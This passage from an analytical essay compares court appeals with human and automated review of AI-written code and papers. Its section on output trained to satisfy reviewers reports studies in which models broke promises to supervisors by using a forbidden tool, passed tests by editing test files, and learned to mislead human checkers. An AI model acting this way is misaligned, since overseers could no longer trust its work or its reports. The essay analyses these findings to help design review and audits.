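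Naito seems too pessimistic in treating AI assistance as a one-time gain that growth will soon use up, because the progress that helps authors write more also improves reviewers' tools. Naito also argues that a person who is responsible for a decision must still check the AI's work, but auditing a sample of AI reviews would take much less time than rechecking them all.

### What a proof checker settles

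In mathematics, a computer can completely take over part of the review. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

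No group of mathematicians could read 722 new papers quickly, but about 45% of them came with proofs that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to confirm that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The program's accuracy doesn't fall as it checks more proofs, and the result doesn't depend on how well the paper reads or who wrote it. A wrong sign in the proof normally makes the check fail.

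The program confirms that the formal statement is true, but a person still has to check that it matches what the paper claims to prove. The two can differ in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are declared to be natural numbers. A theorem can also rest on assumptions that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but empty. Reading the definitions and the final statement takes far less time than reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

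The program can't determine whether a result matters either. ICLR's organizers distinguish a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective but can take enormous work to verify, from its significance, which they call entirely subjective. A proof checker verifies only correctness. It also can't determine whether someone else proved the theorem years ago, or whose ideas the proof builds on. STOC wants a video because authors may be unable to explain even a correct proof.

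To illustrate how much time this could save, suppose an expert needs 20 hours to check a proof and two more to judge the statement, its novelty and its importance.

| Manuscripts with checkable proofs | Expert hours for all 722 |
|---|---|
| None | 15,900 |
| 45% | 9,400 |
| All | 1,400 |

Requiring a machine-checkable proof would cut the experts' work by about nine tenths. They would spend most of their remaining time judging significance, and if the number of papers grew elevenfold, they would be as busy as before. The requirement would exclude authors who can't write such proofs, though AI is making them easier to write. It would also exclude fields whose basic definitions nobody has yet put into Lean, and it would tempt authors to prove a weak formal statement and describe a stronger one in the abstract.

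Few other items can be checked so completely. A computer can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists, or that a program passes its tests, but not that the brief's argument is sound or that the tests cover everything that matters. For most institutions, machine checking will remove some of the work on each item, but they will need one of the other options for the rest.

| Option | Effect on load or capacity | Speed | Main cost | Error it invites |
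|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and preconditions | Can cut filings sharply | About a year | Falls hardest on poor people | Sound but small claims never arrive |
| Barring one person | Removes one source of work | Immediate | A judge must examine the abuse first | A later sound claim goes unheard |
| Limit per author | Small if new authors keep arriving | Immediate | Cheap to run | Groups take turns, and good papers wait |
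| Requiring a qualified reviewer among the authors | Loosely ties papers to reviewers | Next round | Checking who qualifies | Gift authorship, and outsiders kept out |
| Video or audit trail | Deters some careless authors | Next round | Hours of each author's time | Good work rejected for poor presentation |
| Closing a channel | Removes that type of item | Immediate | Loss of useful submissions | Every sound item stopped |
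| Score, cap and waiting | Fixes reviewers' hours, but the queue can grow | Months, to set the weights | Submitters' time | Thorough items delayed, dense ones let through |
| More reviewers | Adds a fixed amount of capacity | Months or years | Pay or volunteers' time | Inexperienced and inconsistent decisions |
| AI assistance | Cuts the time per item | Weeks | Low, plus regular audits | Reviewers share the system's mistakes |
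| Machine checking | Replaces one part of the review | Immediate where tools exist | Putting items into a checkable form | A correct check of the wrong claim |

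## Where the comparison between courts and AI review holds

Most of the measured evidence on overloaded review comes from courts and agencies, and very little of it involves AI. Anyone who uses that evidence to predict what will happen at a journal or a software company is relying on an argument like this one:

1. Reviewers have limited time, and submissions can outgrow it.
2. When that happens, reviewers sort items, delegate the reading and shorten their decisions.
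3. These steps let more errors stand.
4. People inside the institution can't easily see the loss.
5. People who review AI output are in the same position.

If all five premises are true, overloaded reviewers of AI output will also miss more errors, and nobody will notice for some time. The courts' record supports the first two very well. It supports the third less firmly, because Huang's finding that busy courts reversed less often doesn't show that they missed more errors.

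### How far the premises hold for AI output

The first premise holds where people do the reviewing. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that in June 2026 agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests (proposed code changes) a month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The premise is weaker where AI systems do the reviewing, because their capacity can grow with the load.

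Programmers also sort and delegate reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Most decided how much effort an AI-written change deserved by looking at its size, the evidence that it worked, and whether a person would answer questions and maintain it later, rather than rejecting such changes on principle. Earlier research it cites found that automated agents now do a substantial part of the work of reviewing AI-written changes.

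Evidence conflicts on whether reviews are being shortened. Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring programmers' work, compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers and reported a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without review. If that figure is a count and not a share, some of the increase may reflect a larger number of pull requests. In public GitHub projects, however, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of AI agents' changes merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for people's changes. A recorded review can still be very quick, and agents' changes were merged faster than people's in every month of the study.

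The best evidence on the third premise comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

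Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. But better code would also attract fewer comments. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against better code as the explanation, though the typical reviewer had only about 17 reviews, too few to separate the effects of experience and date well. Nobody measured code quality. Yu and colleagues, like Huang, can show that decisions changed but not that they became less accurate.

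The fourth premise is weaker for software than for courts, because bad code often fails visibly. A company still has to trace the failure back to the review, and by then it may have approved thousands more changes.

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend, because AI output differs from appeals in several ways that affect how well reviewers can do.

### A complaint points to the error

An appeals court waits for a losing party to complain rather than searching all the decisions below it for errors. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that this is why appeals can correct errors with few resources. Losing parties have information about whether the decision was wrong, so letting them start appeals directs the court to a small group of cases where errors are most likely.

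Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the condition for this to work perfectly. Let W be what a litigant can expect to gain by appealing a wrong decision, R the expected gain from appealing a right one, and c the cost of an appeal. Litigants will appeal all the wrong decisions and none of the right ones if

W > c > R

If the cost of an appeal, c, is below R, everyone who loses will appeal. The court can then add a fee f such that W > c + f > R.

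Real complaints are much less reliable. About three quarters of American appeals fail, as Shavell (2010) notes in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, and appellants have a reason to appeal too often because they don't pay the court's or their opponent's costs. Even unreliable complaints can help a court find errors, though. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and litigants appeal 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The court then receives 240 appeals, 60 of them against wrong decisions. It reviews about a quarter of all decisions, and 25% of those it reviews are wrong, compared with 10% overall. Each appellant's brief also points to the alleged mistake.

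Most AI output reaches its reviewer without a complaint. The person who submits it may know its weak points but wants it accepted, and a customer whom an agent's mistake will harm usually doesn't know about the review. The reviewer has to look through all 1,000 items without a brief that points out possible errors, so the courts' record is too optimistic a guide to AI review in this respect.

The lack of a complaint also makes it harder to decide which items deserve a preliminary look. In an example from Shavell, a full appeal costs everyone involved a total of $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The preliminary look shows that the chance of reversal is either 10% or 90%. It is worthwhile only if the initial chance of reversal is at least about 23%, and above about 69% a full appeal without it is better. Shavell would let litigants choose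 between the two because, unlike the court, they have some idea of their chances beforehand. If only one AI-written item in fifty has a fault, a preliminary look has to cost far less, relative to the damage it might prevent, than it does in Shavell's example.

AI may be weakening the signal in courts too. If AI cuts the cost of drafting an appeal until c falls below R, people who lost fairly will also find it worthwhile to appeal. A fee could deter them, but it would also deter people with sound but small claims, as the fees for prisoners' lawsuits probably did.

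An institution could create a complainant by paying a person, or running a second AI system, to argue against each item. This would help catch faults visible in the item itself. But such a critic would have no first-hand knowledge of what happened, which is much of what makes a losing party's complaint useful.

### Faults that one model repeats

Appeals mostly concern separate events, although the Ninth Circuit's twenty inconsistent sentencing decisions show that a court can repeat a mistake. A model repeats its mistakes much more often. For *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write 1,050 programs and scanned them for security flaws. The same model tended to put the same flaws into the same features, such as a login page, even when the researchers reworded the request or asked for a different kind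 of application. The scanners detect only certain kinds of flaw, so some of the models' other faults may be less regular.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 code changes, 200 of which have a fault, and the reviewer can recognise 60% of the kinds of fault that occur.

| | 200 unrelated faults | One fault repeated 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors on average | 80 | 80 |
| Missed errors in a particular case | Usually 66 to 94 | None (60% chance) or all 200 (40% chance) |
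| Use of finding one fault | Repairs one change | Shows where to look for the other 199 |

An audit of 150 changes would include at least one faulty change about 95% of the time, whether the faults are unrelated or the agent keeps repeating the same one. If the faults are unrelated, the auditor will typically find a few and can only estimate how many remain. If the agent keeps repeating one fault and the auditor recognises it, the company can search for the other instances and change the agent's instructions. Someone relying on the courts' record would therefore underestimate both what an audit can achieve and how bad the worst case can be.

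Using another company's model as the checker gives less protection than one might expect. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked three AI tools for the same three scripts and found 17 kinds of weakness, nine of which appeared in all three tools' code. With only nine scripts, this is only a hint. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had much more data in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

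Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading their judgments from their internal activity. Both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time in pairs from one family and 8.9% of the time in pairs from different families. With another method of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's error rate mattered at least as much as the similarity between the two, so a company choosing a checker should look first for an accurate one.

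### Output trained to satisfy its reviewer

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a program or another model. A model trained this way may learn to do what its users want or whatever the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards what users want.

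Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that its grader preferred one style of code and its developer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary tasks and measured

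gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the same style when the developer prefers it)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a grader, a user or a developer. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please each time.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In one test, which concerned honesty instead of style, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task. The full paper gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

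| Version of o3 | Trained to believe the grader rewards finishing the task | Trained to believe the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any invented documents as it did in the 87% condition. It became honest only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of their four main tests. They tested versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI released. But two other models, which Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat, also moved towards the grader. The average gap on a style question rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

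Reviewers' approvals are not always used to train the agent, but the finding matters most when they are, because the agent may then learn to produce whatever reviewers approve, including work with faults they don't notice. An older experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), found this effect after training models to win human approval. The models did not get better at the task, but people checking their programs misjudged them 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%.

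Lawyers also learn to please judges, but an opposing lawyer normally gets to answer them, and nobody has adjusted them thousands of times to produce whatever a judge approves. Here too, the courts' record is an overly optimistic guide to AI review. The finding also affects how to run an audit. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader may do worse work when it expects none, so its work could be worse on the fast track than on the full track. Auditors should draw their sample after the agent has finished, so that nothing in the task can reveal which items they will read.

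### Machine checks and the freedom to refuse

Two other differences favor the reviewers of AI output, and both make the courts' record too pessimistic a guide to AI review. First, a machine can check some of that output, completely for a formal proof and partly for code that has tests, whereas no program can determine whether a trial was fair. But Redwood Research's two models had learned to pass their tests by editing the test files, so an agent should not be able to change the tests used to check its work.

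The second is that a court has to decide every appeal that meets its rules, while most other reviewers may turn away a whole class of items. Software projects on GitHub can limit how many pull requests an outsider has open, or stop accepting pull requests. Few popular projects turn away all AI-assisted work. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, and 78% of those policies allowed AI-assisted work.

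Rejecting a class of work is especially useful when faults repeat. A factory that finds several bad parts in a sample can return the whole delivery, and a company can reject everything an agent wrote in a week and have it redone. But a court that found three wrong decisions by one trial judge could not reverse all of that judge's other decisions without reading them. Rejection does little harm only when nobody has much at stake in the rejected items, and somebody usually does in a newcomer's work.

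### A journal receiving AI-written papers

A journal resembles a court in most of these respects. Its papers come from many authors with different data and questions, so most of their faults are unrelated. Judging a paper's importance also takes an expert's time, which is already scarce. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among journal editors, one editor reported inviting about five people to get two reviews.

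One editor on the panel also said that careful authors now use AI to polish their papers, which makes the papers harder to reject quickly at the first screening and sends more of them on to associate editors. Another warned that overwhelmed editors may favor authors they already know, which would amount to sorting papers by their authors' reputation.

As at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, complaints reveal only one kind of error, which at a journal is the rejection of a sound paper. A journal could apply Shavell's condition by letting authors appeal a quick rejection for a deposit, refundable if the appeal succeeded. Authors who knew their work was sound would worry less about losing the deposit than authors who were trying their luck. To find flawed papers that reviewers had accepted, the journal would need audits and readers' reports.

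Machine checks help mainly with invented references. Refusing all AI-written papers would be unfair to authors who use AI only to improve their English, and hard to enforce against those who conceal it. A journal therefore has few advantages that a court lacks, and its editors should treat the courts' record as a warning. That record may even understate the risk to journals, because nobody argues against a paper before the reviewers read it, unlike a court filing.

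### A company whose staff approve agents' code changes

A company has more options than a court or a journal. A few models may write most of its code, so a modest audit can reveal faults that occur in hundreds of changes. The company can also test every change, bar agents from sensitive code such as payments, and have rejected work redone at little cost. Perhaps most usefully, it can correct the source of the errors by changing the agent's instructions or replacing the model, whereas an appeals court relies on trial judges reading its opinions. A company that does all this should be able to handle a load that would overwhelm a court of the same size.

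A company that only asks its staff to click "approve" gets none of these benefits. Its reviewers have no complainant to guide them, may become less careful with practice, and may be looking at code from a model that was rewarded in training for appearing correct. They may also be approving work they asked the agent to do, which an appeals judge would not be allowed to do. Review at such a company will probably work less well than the courts' record suggests.

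Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to tell which kind of company one is dealing with. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behavior without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would stop developing that piece, and hold any release that depends on it, until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company that has committed to such a rule. This audit would expose people who approve code without reading it. But someone can understand a program well and still miss a fault, so the company would also need to re-examine a sample of the code.
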